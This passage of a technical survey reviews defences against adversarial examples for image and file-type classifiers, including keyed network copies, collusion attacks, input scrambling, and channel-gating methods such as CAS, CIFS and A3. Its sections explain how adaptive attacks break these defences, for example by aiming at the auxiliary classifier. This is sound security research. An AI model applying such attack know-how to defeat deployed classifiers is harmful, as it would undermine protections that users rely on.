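The only comparison between parts of the system is on LeNet-5. It covers two ordinary networks, two with the detector's training alone, and two with both modules. No network has the guard alone, so the guard's contribution has to be calculated by subtracting the results for the detector's training from the results for both modules. For several attacks, that contribution is negative. In the high-confidence C&W attack at learning rate 0.5, the detector's training alone produced a 57.5-point gap between target and source accuracy,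 and adding the guard cut the gap to 25.3 points. Detection rose from 2.38% to 16.02%, which doesn't make up the difference. With the detector's training alone, the target misclassified at most 42.5% of the images, since its accuracy was at least 57.5%. With both modules it misclassified 70%, and even if every alarm was for a misclassified image, 54% of the images were misclassified and unflagged.

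The guard helped elsewhere. Under 50-step DeepFool, the gap grew from 78.2 to 87.4 points. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that the system does worse on LeNet-5 because that network has few channels. That is plausible, but LeNet-5 also differs from ResNet-18 in depth and dataset, and they didn't vary the number of channels by itself. So the module that gives dynamic channel manipulation its name has not been shown experimentally to block transfer.

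A larger gap is that Shumailov and colleagues test only one source against one target. They adopt Kerckhoffs's principle, which assumes the attacker knows everything except the key. Such an attacker could train ten copies of the network with ten made-up keys, or buy ten cameras, and search for an image that fools all ten.

### Tracing an image back to its key

Different keys may leave different marks on the images that attackers build. Cryptographers call the use of such marks traitor tracing. A pay-TV company, for example, might use them to find out which customer's card a pirate copied. Shumailov and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on 5,000 adversarial images and used it to identify which of four keys had produced each of 10,000 others. They scored it by F1, which combines precision (how often it is right when it names a key) and recall (what share of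 a key's images it finds) and reaches 1 only if both are perfect.

| Key of the source network | F1, FGSM images only | F1, FGSM, DeepFool and C&W images |
|---|---|---|
| $0.1x^2 - x + 2 < 3$ | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| $x^2 - 22x + 120 < 10$ | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| $2x^2 + 3x + 5 < 6$ | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| $2x^2 + 4x + 5 < 6$ | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| All four together | 0.72 | 0.40 |

Guessing among four equally common keys would give precision and recall of about 0.25. For the two most distinctive keys, precision stays above 0.8 on the mixed attacks while recall drops below 0.3, so the classifier misses most of their images but is usually right when it attributes one to them. For the two similar keys, precision is about a third, so about two in three attributions to them are wrong. A vendor would want higher precision before revoking a customer's device. The classifier also trains on an average of 1,250 images per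 suspect, which is feasible with four keys but much harder with thousands.

Shumailov and colleagues don't propose a key for every device. A camera maker might give each bank its own key and split its cheap cameras into a few dozen families that each share one, as some makers of pay-TV smartcards have done. Devices within a family are identical, so if there are 40 equal families, one captured camera exposes 2.5% of the cheap cameras. Someone buying at random would need about 171 cameras on average to get one from each family. That may well deter a vandal, but it wouldn't deter an organised group if each camera costs a few dollars.

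### Making copies cheaply

*Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes how to make new copies of a trained network without training each one. Each copy gets a small added component, built from a secret seed, that creates steep peaks and dips in the network's output scores. An attack that follows the gradient ends up in a nearby dip. Because the dips are in different places in other copies, the image it finds shouldn't fool them.

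The replication rate is the share of images fooling the attacker's copy that also fool the victim's. The attacks query the network and see only the predicted label. With GeoDA on CIFAR-10, the rate was 27.0% between separately trained networks and 9.2% between rewritten copies. With HopSkipJump on German traffic signs, the rates were 7.0% and 0.5%. A separately trained copy took 3,800 seconds of training and 78 megabytes of storage. A rewritten copy needed no training, took 2 kilobytes of storage and added 0.4 milliseconds to the 3.5 needed for each image. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 96.3% to 94.5%.

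These attacks shrink their changes until the image is just past the class boundary, so like DeepFool they produce images that transfer poorly anyway. That explains why even separate training gets the rate down to 7%. The rewritten copies all contain the same original network, and the holes distract the attacker from the network's weaknesses without removing them.

Colluding buyers can find them. Zhang and colleagues averaged the outputs of several copies, ran DeepFool on the average and kept only images that fooled every copy. With more copies, the differences between them cancelled out more and the attack worked on the victim more often. *Adaptive Attractors* (Zhang, Fang and Chang, 2023) explains that this happens because, as the number of copies rises, a larger share of the change in the output comes from the original network rather than the added component. With a fixed component, success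 grew linearly with the number of copies.

Their remedy resembles Sitatapatra's guard in that a fixed secret now acts with a strength that depends on the image. The component's weight is large when the network's top two scores are very close or very far apart, and small in between. With this change, attack success levelled off at about 15% even with forty colluding copies, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose slightly to 95.1%. In a second collusion attack, with up to ten copies, they couldn't tell whether success was levelling off or still slowly climbing.

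In *Adaptive Attractors*, the varying weight also protected the attacker's own copy, where GeoDA's success fell from 94.8% to 25.6%. *Adaptive Attractors* suggests that the attack may cycle without converging because its target keeps changing. Failure to converge is a classic symptom of gradient masking, so the 15% could rise if someone designed an attack around the weighting rule.

*VeilNN*, described in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, late 2026), alters the network's insides more thoroughly. It gives each user's app a different network derived from one original. It inserts groups of extra units whose contributions to the next layer cancel out, perturbs the weights to make those units hard to pick out, and then splits, merges and adds layers. At the recommended strength, an adversarial image built on one user's copy fooled other copies 45.51%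 of the time, and accuracy on clean images fell by about 3%. Retraining was the only other method that came close. Adversarial training did not stop any of the attacks from transferring to other devices, as one would expect when every device carries the same network.

They argue that the best attack directions on two copies diverge as the singular values of the weights (the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs) differ more. They bound an attack's chance of transferring by a constant times the cosine of the angle between those directions. But the derivation assumes small differences. If each singular value changes by at most 10%, the cosine can't fall below 0.98, so the bound hardly changes. The protection they measured must come from larger changes than the argument covers.

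An attacker who had the original network succeeded 80.03% of the time, a more worrying result for any scheme that derives all its copies from one network. Zhang, Chen and colleagues note that someone might reconstruct the original by comparing many devices, and they rearranged the layers partly to prevent this. Sitatapatra's copies needn't come from the same original network, although copies fine-tuned from the same pretrained network would.

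### Attackers who make their own keys

The test that Sitatapatra lacks has been done on a different kind of classifier. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied Magika, a neural network that Google uses to identify file types and that Gmail uses to route attachments to the right malware scanner. Magika was open source and Gmail ran the same weights, so attackers effectively had a copy. Changing 13 bytes was enough to disguise 90% of files without breaking them. Nasr and colleagues cite Sitatapatra as a similar attempt to use ideas from cryptography to stop attacks from transferring between models.

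They first tested a private copy retrained from a different random start as a defense. An attack that changed 10 bytes and was built on one other copy succeeded 35% of the time. As the attacker trained more copies and looked for changes that fooled all of them, the success rate approached that of an attack on the target itself. Changing which bytes the private model reads made it much harder to transfer an attack from a single copy, but attackers who trained up to 4,096 variants with random guesses of those bytes still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Fine-tuning the public model so that its gradients pointed away from the private model's also failed, because the attacker could fine-tune more models in the same way.

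Sitatapatra's $\gamma$ probably has the same weakness as the random start. Attackers can imitate its random effect on training by drawing their own values, and the networks still learn the same task from the same pixels. This is a prediction, since nobody has run the experiment on the guard. The detector might hold up better because each key constrains activations to a different range, but it barely reacts to PGD.

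The defence that worked for Nasr and colleagues scrambles each file before it reaches the private model, using one round of the AES cipher with a secret key to mix the bytes within each block of 16. The model is trained on the scrambled bytes. An attacker who trained 512 models with different keys and searched for changes that fooled all of them had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file, and Google has deployed it in Gmail. Full AES has at least ten rounds, but accuracy drops sharply with more rounds because a classifier can't learn much from well-encrypted data.

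Training can undo the effect of $\gamma$ but not of the key. A network can learn to compensate for a channel scaled by 0.1, but it can't learn weights that unscramble the input so thoroughly that two copies rely on the same bytes. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the method would carry over to harder tasks, where the patterns are subtler than the differences between file types. They also say that someone who has the key, or who can query the target many times, could still defeat the defense.

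Work on images supports the doubt. In *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification*, Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues shuffled pixels with secret keys before classifying them, and combined up to 25 classifiers, each with its own key. (They call these classifiers "channels", but they are not feature maps.) On MNIST, the error under one C&W attack fell from 8.85% with one classifier to 3.51% with 25. On CIFAR-10, the shuffling destroyed so much local detail that the error on clean images was 47% with one classifier and 39% with 25, against 21% with no defence. Shuffling within small blocks destroys less detail. According to *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2024), it can also make attacks transfer less between models that share an architecture but have different keys.

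Adaptive attacks have also broken keyed defences for images. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (2022) introduces a key-based defence for CIFAR-10 classifiers, along with an adaptive attack that completely defeated an earlier keyed defence. The new defence withstood the same scrutiny, though the paper still describes its robustness as "apparent".

### How different can two networks be?

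Every scheme in this section depends on copies that agree on ordinary images and disagree on adversarial ones. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that, for linear models, how well an attack transfers depends directly on how similar the two models are. The researchers also attacked the best model with FGSM, then searched among models of nearly equal accuracy for the one that performed best under the attack. The stronger the attack, the less that model's predictions resembled those of the original model.

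Models can be trained to differ from one another. In *DRIFT* (2025), the defender trains several input filters so that their gradients diverge. Attacks built on one filter, using 40 PGD steps and a limit of 4/255, mostly failed on the others. But two networks that do the same job must have something in common. *TransferBreaker* (2026), which concerns speech recognition, says that training models along different paths reduces the overlap between the changes that fool each one, but some basic directions remain common to all of them. An attacker with many copies finds those common directions. A random $\gamma$ is not designed to push networks apart, so there is no particular reason to expect it to affect them.

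An attacker may not need a copy. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) modelled an attacker who has training images, uses the defended classifier to label them and trains a stand-in on those labels. Against this attacker, seven of nine recent defences improved on an undefended network by less than 25%. None of the nine was a keyed network like Sitatapatra, but the method would apply to one whenever the attacker can query it. A bank's camera whose output outsiders can't see is therefore safer from this attack than an online service.

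Secrecy is therefore more useful than Kerckhoffs's principle suggests. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports transfer attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in which attackers did better when their own model and the target were both defended or both undefended, so revealing only that a model had a defence could make it easier to attack. Kerckhoffs's principle is still the right test for a design, because secrets leak. But even a vendor whose guard passes that test can weaken its security by announcing which of its cameras carry the guard.

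## Soft gates that suppress suspicious channels

Sitatapatra's gates are meant to make copies of a network differ. Other researchers have used soft gates, with no secret, to make a single network harder to fool even for an attacker who has its weights. During adversarial training, the network learns gates that turn down the channels adversarial images seem to exploit. Early tests seemed to show large gains in robustness, but most of these gains disappeared when attackers targeted the part of the network that sets the gates.

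### What adversarial images do to channels

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing* (2021), Bai, Zeng and colleagues compared the channels of ResNet-18 and VGG16 on clean CIFAR-10 images and on images attacked with PGD. They averaged the activation of each of the 512 channels in the next-to-last layer. PGD images produced higher averages than clean ones and spread the activity more evenly across channels. The researchers then counted a channel as on if its average exceeded 1% of the largest. Clean images of a single class switched on some channels almost every time and others rarely. Adversarial images switched on the rarely used channels much more often and the commonly used ones less often.

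Adversarial training brought the high averages back down but only partly restored the pattern. In ResNet-18, roughly 150 rarely used channels still responded to adversarial images. Bai and colleagues call these channels redundant and think they explain part of the remaining vulnerability.

*CIFS* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sorted the same 512 channels by the weight that the final layer gives each one when scoring the true class. A channel with a negative weight counts as evidence against that class. Even after adversarial training, attacked images activated about 150 of these channels much more strongly than clean images did. Under 20 steps of PGD (PGD-20), the network classified 69.0% of automobiles correctly but only 16.7% of cats. The most active channels were also the ones with the largest weights for automobiles, but not for cats.

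These patterns don't show that the channels cause the vulnerability, because they are partly a result of any successful attack. ResNet-18 computes each class score as a weighted sum of those 512 averages, so an attack that changes the answer has to lower channels that favour the true class or raise channels that count against it. Yan and colleagues concede that they have only an intuitive explanation for why adjusting channels improves robustness.

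### Gating by the predicted class

Bai and colleagues' method, channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS), adds a small auxiliary classifier partway through the network. It averages each channel $u_c$ to get $z_c$, as squeeze-and-excitation does, and uses the averages to guess the image's class. The classifier has one weight $M_{c,k}$ for each channel $c$ and class $k$, and the weights of the class it guesses become the gates:

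$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \sum_c z_c M_{c,k}, \qquad \tilde{u}_c = M_{c,\hat{y}}\,u_c$$

If the auxiliary classifier predicts "cat", CAS keeps the channels that matter for cats strong and weakens the rest. During training, CAS uses the weights of the true class instead of the predicted class. The training loss adds the auxiliary classifier's error, weighted by $\beta$, to the network's own.

The method's gain in robustness depends on multiplying the channels by the gates. When Bai and colleagues kept the auxiliary classifier and its loss but left the channels unchanged, accuracy under PGD-20 was 44.20%, below the 46.50% of plain adversarial training. With the gates, it was 48.88%. The method worked best after the network's last block, where channels relate most closely to classes. When placed after the second block, it reduced accuracy on clean images to 71.89%.

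Among white-box attacks, the gains were largest against a version of the C&W attack that stays within the usual limit on pixel changes. When Bai and colleagues combined CAS with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean and attacked images, accuracy under C&W rose from 50.90% to 67.17%. The same network scored 65.21% under FGSM, a one-step attack. Higher accuracy under an iterative attack like C&W than under a one-step attack is a common sign of masked gradients.

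### Why the auxiliary classifier becomes the target

To see what can go wrong, suppose a layer has three channels and the network has to tell cats from dogs. The auxiliary classifier's weights are (1, 0.1, 0.3) for cats and (0.1, 1, 0.3) for dogs, and the final layer uses the same weights.

| | Channel averages | Auxiliary scores (cat, dog) | Gates used | Final scores (cat, dog) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
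| Clean image | 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.77, 0.68 | Cat | 0.64, 0.15 |
| Attacked image | 0.54, 0.56, 0.40 | 0.72, 0.73 | Dog | 0.15, 0.60 |

On the clean image, the auxiliary classifier scores "cat" slightly above "dog", and the gates turn this narrow margin into a wide one. The choice of gates is a hard switch with no useful gradient, so a PGD attack on only the final scores treats the gates as constants. With the cat gates fixed, the attacker has to lower channel 1 and raise channel 2 by more than 0.5 each to make "dog" win. But a shift of just over 0.05 is enough to fool the auxiliary classifier, and the network then uses the dog gates, which widen the margin in favour of the wrong answer.

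Training makes this worse. CAS chooses the gates with the true label during training, so the later layers never learn to recover from wrong ones. Bai and colleagues also note that an auxiliary classifier near the end of a network learns to make much the same predictions as the final layer. That classifier then duplicates the final layer's job but has no gate to protect it.

Bai and colleagues did attack both classifiers together, but with a fixed balance between them. Yan and colleagues let the attacker choose the balance by varying $\beta$ in the loss that the attack maximises:

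$$L_\beta = \frac{1}{1+\beta}\,L_{\text{final}} + \frac{\beta}{(1+\beta)\,S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} L_{\text{aux},s}$$

Here $S$ is the number of auxiliary classifiers, which was two in these tests. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100 steps of PGD (PGD-100) for ResNet-18 with CAS and with CIFS, which Yan and colleagues proposed as an improvement on CAS. Plain adversarial training scored 44.72%.

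| What the attack targets | CAS | CIFS |
|---|---|---|
| Final output only (β = 0) | 88.24% | 49.94% |
| Mostly the final output (β = 0.1) | 62.40% | 49.42% |
| Both (β = 2) | 50.62% | 48.79% |
| Mostly the auxiliary classifiers (β = 10) | 47.70% | 48.70% |
| Both auxiliary classifiers only | 46.55% | 48.82% |
| First auxiliary classifier only | 43.22% | 52.82% |
| Second auxiliary classifier only | 87.72% | 50.03% |

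CAS's accuracy under this attack, 88.24%, is higher than its 86.73% on clean images, so the attack was failing and the score is not evidence of robustness. When the attack targeted the first auxiliary classifier, CAS was 1.5 points less accurate than a network without gates. Targeting the second had almost no effect, which fits the example above. The second classifier reads channels that the first one's gates have already pushed towards one class, while nothing protects the first.

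Yan and colleagues had a reason to want CAS to look weak, and Bai and colleagues had reached a different result with a similar test. When Bai and colleagues attacked only the auxiliary classifier, they measured 47.99% accuracy under PGD-20, slightly above the 46.50% for plain adversarial training. The networks weren't identical, since Bai and colleagues got their best results with one CAS module and Yan and colleagues tested two. But the two groups' results agree where the attacks are alike. Under PGD-20, Yan and colleagues measured 49.76% for CAS at β = 2 and 46.62% for the plain network. That is a gain of about three points, compared with just over two for Bai and colleagues. Their tests differ mainly in how freely the attacker could choose a target.

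### CIFS: gating by relevance to two classes

CIFS stands for channel-wise importance-based feature selection. It keeps the auxiliary classifier, which Yan and colleagues call a probe, but uses its guess more cautiously. The probe first computes a score $p_i$ for each class. CIFS then works out how much each channel contributes to the $k$ highest scores. It does so by imagining a small amount $\delta_c$ added to every activation in channel $c$ and measuring how fast the sum of those scores changes:

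$$g_c = \frac{\partial}{\partial \delta_c}\sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} p_i(\delta)\,\Big|_{\delta=0}$$

Finally, it turns these relevances into gates that are never negative:

$$m_c = \frac{\exp(g_c/T)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j/T)}, \qquad \tilde{u}_c = m_c\,u_c$$

The temperature $T$ controls how sharply the gates favour the most relevant channels, and Yan and colleagues set it to 1. They compute the relevances from a probe. Using the network's real output instead would introduce gradients of gradients into training, and a second gated layer would add another order of gradient, which makes training unstable.

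They tried three ways of turning relevance into gates. A steep S-curve, which leaves helpful channels unchanged and nearly removes harmful ones, raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 46.64% to 49.87%. Softplus, which scales helpful channels in proportion to their relevance, reached 50.38%. The formula above reached 51.23%. With it, the trained network came to rely on a few strong channels while the rest stayed mostly inactive.

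Yan and colleagues set $k$ to 2 because the true class usually stays among the top two predictions under attack. Their adversarially trained ResNet-18 ranked the true class first on 46.62% of PGD-20 images, but in the top two on 71.71%. Gates based only on the top prediction would therefore favour the wrong class on more than half of the attacked images. Using the top two usually keeps channels that support the right class. In the example above, where the attack swapped "cat" and "dog", gates based on both classes together wouldn't have changed.

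| Classes used to set the gates | Probe's accuracy when attacked directly | Final accuracy under that attack | Final accuracy under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.24% | 47.24% | 47.24% |
| 2 | 48.72% | 54.96% | 51.23% |
| 3 | 47.59% | 55.39% | 49.91% |

With one class, the three figures are identical, so fooling the probe was enough to fool the network, which is the weakness of CAS. With two classes, the network still classified about 6% of images correctly after the attack had fooled the probe, and the attacker had to search for a better balance between attacking the probe and attacking the network. Results with three classes were slightly worse overall, which Yan and colleagues attribute to noise from irrelevant classes.

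### How much CIFS gains

At the end of training, ResNet-18 with CIFS scored 48.70% under the strongest PGD-100 attack, four points more than the plain network. This comparison favors CIFS because adversarially trained networks overfit, so their robust accuracy peaks partway through training and then falls, even as the training loss keeps improving. The plain network peaked around epoch 75 of 120, while the network with CIFS peaked around epoch 90 and then held steady.

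A developer can avoid most of this loss by saving the best version of the network during training. At each network's best epoch on ResNet-18, CIFS scored 49.76% under PGD-100 and the plain network 49.47%. On the larger WRN-28-10, the plain network did better, at 54.17% against 52.03%. Yan and colleagues suggest that CIFS reduces the network's capacity by suppressing channels. They argue that comparing networks at the end of training is reasonable because overtrained models tend to overfit. That supports CIFS as a way to reduce overfitting, but in these tests it had little or no advantage over saving the plain network's best epoch.

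CIFS also doesn't improve every training method. TRADES alone scored 48.83% under PGD-100, and adding CIFS lowered this to 43.65%, which is worse than plain adversarial training. With friendly adversarial training, which starts with mild adversarial images and moves to harder ones, CIFS raised accuracy from 45.35% to 49.52%.

Yan and colleagues also ran two of AutoAttack's attacks, Auto-PGD and Square Attack, on 2,000 images. At the last epoch, ResNet-18 scored 44.00% without gates, 42.70% with CAS and 46.20% with CIFS. With 2,000 images, each score has a margin of error of about two points, so CIFS's 2.2-point gain isn't much larger than that margin. The test also doesn't show whether any gain would remain at the best epoch.

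### A gate for every activation

*Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks Using Element-Wise Activation Scaling* (2022) extends CAS from channels to individual activations. Its auxiliary classifier reads every activation in a layer, not just channel averages, and its weights for the predicted class give each activation its own gate. This is meant to preserve useful information that may remain at some positions in a distorted channel, which a single gate for the whole channel would suppress.

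On ResNet-18, reported accuracy under C&W rose from 44.70% to 82.35%, which is 2.38 points below accuracy on clean images. Accuracy under FGSM was 65.78%, so a one-step attack again lowered accuracy more than an iterative one. The appendix explains the result. The attack in the main results gave the auxiliary classifier a weight of only 0.01, the same as in training. The paper then repeated the attack on the same network with other weights.

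| Weight on the auxiliary classifier | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.33% | 84.60% |
| 0.01 (headline result) | 64.84% | 82.35% |
| 0.1 | 56.22% | 60.91% |
| 0.5 | 47.55% | 47.90% |
| 10 | 46.66% | 46.79% |
| Plain adversarial training | 44.33% | 44.70% |

The gain shrinks from 37.65 points to about two. On a larger WideResNet, the gain under PGD-20 falls from almost 13 points to 0.13. The paper concludes that the network remains more robust than the plain one, which is true, but the advantage is far smaller than the headline result. The abstract of the peer-reviewed version, *Improving robustness of convolutional neural networks using element-wise activation scaling* (2023), still reports 82.35%.

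The same problem may have affected the choice of training weight. The paper tried six weights and chose 0.01 because it gave the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. If it tested each network with the weight used in training, as it did for the headline result, the smallest weight had an unfair advantage because it gave the attacker the least reason to attack the auxiliary classifier.

### Corrections that the network computes at test time

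CAS and CIFS set their gates in a single pass. Other defences run a small optimisation for every image, either to clean up the image or to adjust the network. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) tested nine of these defences and found that none clearly improved on a fixed network. Four made an already robust network weaker, in one case cutting its accuracy from 49.3% to 43.8%. Inference took 2 to 518 times as long as with the fixed network.

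Chen and colleagues' method, which adjusts hidden activations, is the closest of the nine to a channel gate. They assumed that an attack pushes activations further from their normal pattern with each layer. For each image, the method searches for corrections to add to each layer's output so that the activations better fit a simplified model of normal ones. They reported 50% accuracy under PGD at a small perturbation limit of 2/255, and argued that attacking the corrections directly was infeasible, partly because the gradients of the search were too hard to compute.

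Croce and colleagues rebuilt the defence and measured its accuracy at 34.5% on adversarial inputs made by attacking the underlying network. Accuracy fell to 9.5% under a BPDA attack that ran the search normally but treated its corrections as constants when computing gradients. Auto-PGD lowered it to 5.6%.

Attackers broke this defence by treating its adjustment as fixed, but the same shortcut makes CAS look strong. The difference probably lies in what the adjustment does. Chen and colleagues' corrections pull activations towards a general pattern that doesn't depend on class, so an attacker can ignore how the corrections are computed and still find a useful direction. CAS's gates commit the network to one class, so an attacker who ignores how the gates are computed can't find a direction that moves the network away from that class.

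One of the nine defences nudges each image to make the network more confident in whatever it already predicts, which makes attacks that rely on the network's scores less effective. Its reported accuracy was 79.2%, but RayS, a query attack that needs only the predicted label, cut that to 66.6%, the same as for the fixed network. CAS also widens margins, and Bai and colleagues reported their largest gains against NAttack, a query attack, in one case from 45.05% to 83.32%. NAttack follows the network's output scores, so it has the same weakness as PGD aimed at the final output. A label-only attack would better test whether CAS stops attackers who can only send queries.

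By default, AutoAttack returns the clean image when it fails to find an adversarial one. Some researchers had run it on a robust fixed network and then tested their adaptive version on the results, so most of their test images were clean. One defence reached 60.9% accuracy this way. When Croce and colleagues instead tested it on the strongest perturbations, including those that hadn't fooled the fixed network, its accuracy was 52.2%, below the fixed network's 53.9%.

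### Newer gates under AutoAttack

Later designs are meant to repair suspicious activations, not just suppress them. Feature separation and recalibration (FSR; Kim et al., 2023) learns a mask that splits activations into robust and non-robust ones, and passes the non-robust ones through a small extra network meant to recover useful information from them.

Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, used AutoAttack to compare FSR, CAS, CIFS and their own gate, A3, with a plain network. They tested three datasets (CIFAR-10, its 100-class version CIFAR-100, and the 200-class Tiny ImageNet), two networks and three kinds of adversarial training, which gave 18 comparisons for each defence. CAS and CIFS did worse than the plain network in all 18. FSR did better in 14, although its gains on CIFAR-10 were between 0.3 and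 1.6 points. Gonçalves and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but they ran each defence with its original code and recommended settings.

Four papers have now published AutoAttack results for CAS on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, and they don't agree.

| Paper | Attacks used | Plain adversarial training | With CAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | All four | 41.90% | 44.74% |
| Yan and colleagues | Auto-PGD and Square, 2,000 images | 44.00% | 42.70% |
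| *Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks Using Element-Wise Activation Scaling* | One version of Auto-PGD, and Square | 39.35% | 65.31% |
| Gonçalves and colleagues | All four | 44.28% | 43.40% |

The 65.31% is almost certainly too high. The same paper's element-wise gates scored 63.22% under this test but 46.66% under its weighted PGD attack. A standard set of attacks that doesn't target the gate can therefore overestimate robustness by more than 16 points. In the other three results, CAS ranges from slightly better to slightly worse than no gate.

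A3 has the strongest evidence of any recent soft gate. Like Sitatapatra's guard, it multiplies the channel averages by a learned matrix. From the result it computes a mask $m_c$ close to 0 or 1 for each channel. It then compares the total size $s_1$ of all activations with the size $s_2$ of those in the masked channels:

$$f = \frac{\ln(1+s_2)}{\ln(1+s_1)}, \qquad \tilde{u}_c = u_c\,\big(1 - f\,m_c - (1-f)(1-m_c)\big)$$

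If $s_1$ is 100 and the masked channels account for half of it, $f$ is 0.85. The gate multiplies masked channels by 0.15 and all the others by 0.85. If the masked channels account for a tenth of $s_1$, $f$ is 0.52 and the gate roughly halves every channel.

During training, A3 also computes a second version of each image's activations, in which the gate amplifies the channels it would normally weaken. One extra loss applies when the weakened activations of an adversarial image produce a larger error than the amplified ones. Another pulls the outputs for clean and adversarial images together and away from the amplified output. At inference, the network uses only the weakened activations. The module adds about 0.4% to ResNet-18's computation, compared with 3.6% for FSR.

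A3 beat the plain network under AutoAttack in all 18 comparisons, by 0.9 to 4.3 points. Another add-on module did better than A3 in two of the Tiny ImageNet comparisons, although Gonçalves and colleagues write that A3 scored highest throughout. They also say that A3 passes checks for masked gradients.

Their own ablation suggests that most of the gain comes from training rather than the gate. They switched off the gate at inference in a ResNet-18 trained with A3 on CIFAR-10.

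| Network | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| Trained with A3, gate off | 51.56% | 46.72% |
| Trained with A3, gate on | 58.66% | 47.28% |

Under AutoAttack, training with A3 adds 2.4 points and switching on the gate adds only another 0.6. Under PGD-20, the gate adds 7.1. This gap suggests that the gate mostly hampers PGD's search instead of removing adversarial images. The 0.6 points could also shrink under an attack aimed at the mask itself, which AutoAttack doesn't include.

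Soft gates can also weight whole networks instead of channels. *Divided We Fall* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2025) combines nine ResNet-18 classifiers, of which one was trained on clean images, four on FGSM images and four on PGD images. A gating network weights each classifier for every input, and training then adjusts all of them together. Meymani and Razavi-Far report more than 90% accuracy on clean images and better resistance to FGSM and PGD than earlier mixtures of this kind. Their attacks compute gradients through the gate and all nine classifiers, which tests the defense better than attacks that ignore the gate.

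They also argue that masked gradients can't explain their results, because accuracy falls steadily as the attack gets stronger. Bai and colleagues made the same argument for CAS, whose accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 79.15% at a perturbation limit of 2/255 to 2.48% at 32/255. But Yan and colleagues' attack on the auxiliary classifier showed that accuracy can fall this way even when the reported score is badly overestimated. Attacking the gating network on its own would be a more informative test.

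## Hard gates that switch channels on and off

A hard gate either runs a channel or skips it, which saves computation that a soft gate would still do. It can also make the network's output jump when an image changes slightly, and attacks that follow gradients work poorly when the output jumps. Researchers have tried to use these jumps as a defence, but the defence failed once attackers stopped relying on the gradient at a single point.

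### Why the output jumps

In a typical design, a small gating network reads the features of the image and gives unit $i$, which may be a channel or a whole layer, a score $G_i(x)$ between 0 and 1. A threshold $\tau$ turns the score into a gate:

$$g_i = \begin{cases} 1, & G_i(x) \ge \tau \\ 0, & G_i(x) < \tau \end{cases}$$

Pan, Foo and colleagues (2023), in *GradMDM*, tested several networks of this kind, all with a threshold of 0.5. A channel that scores 0.51 runs, and one that scores 0.49 contributes nothing.

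Suppose an image has a single pixel with brightness $x$, and the network scores the correct class as

$$s(x) = 1 - x + g(x), \qquad g(x) = 1 \text{ if } x \ge 0.5, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

The $1 - x$ term comes from channels that always run, and the gated channel adds 1 when it runs. An attacker who wants to lower the score starts at $x = 0.45$, where the gate is closed, the score is 0.55 and the slope is −1, so brightening the pixel seems to help. A step of 0.1 should lower the score to 0.45, but it opens the gate, and the score rises to 1.45. The slope there is still −1, so the next step brightens the pixel further. An attacker who follows only the gradient never gets back to the low scores below the threshold.

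ReLU doesn't cause this problem because its slope changes at zero but its output doesn't jump. An attacker misled by a gradient in a ReLU network can usually fix the error by taking a smaller step, but with a hard gate, a smaller step only delays the jump.

### A defence made of jumps

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, set out to create as many jumps as possible. They replaced ReLU with a function that keeps the $k$ largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero:

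$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j, & y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest elements of } y \\ 0, & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Xiao and colleagues set $k$ as a fixed share $\gamma$ of the layer's activations. In a layer with 256 channels of 14 by 14, a share of 0.1 keeps 5,017 of the 50,176 activations. They ranked all the activations in a layer together because this worked better than ranking them within each channel. Their method therefore switches single activations on or off. Feature boosting and suppression also keeps only the top-ranked units, but it ranks whole channels.

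The jumps can be large. When a tiny change to the image pushes one activation out of the top $k$ and lets another in, the two have almost the same value, but the next layer may weight them very differently. If both are about 0.6 and the weights are +1 and −1, the swap changes the next layer's input by about 1.2. A smaller $\gamma$ raises the value at which activations swap, which makes the jumps larger.

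The jumps are also close together. Xiao and colleagues proved that in a wide enough layer with random weights, almost any change to the input above a certain size alters the set of winners, unless it only rescales the input. This threshold shrinks as the layer gets wider. The network can still learn because in a wide layer, different training images have almost entirely different winners. A weight update changes the winners for only a few images, so the loss summed over all images changes fairly smoothly.

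They also argued that BPDA shouldn't work because the attacker would need a smooth stand-in at every layer, and the errors would build up. They aimed to make adversarial inputs hard to find, and accepted that the inputs would still exist.

The table shows their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with $\gamma = 0.1$ and a limit of 0.031 on pixel changes. Robust accuracy is the lowest figure from five attacks.

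| Training | Clean accuracy, ReLU | Clean accuracy, k-winners | Robust accuracy, ReLU | Robust accuracy, k-winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 89.3% | 0.0% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.5% | 78.9% | 43.6% | 50.7% |
| TRADES | 79.7% | 76.6% | 49.8% | 55.0% |

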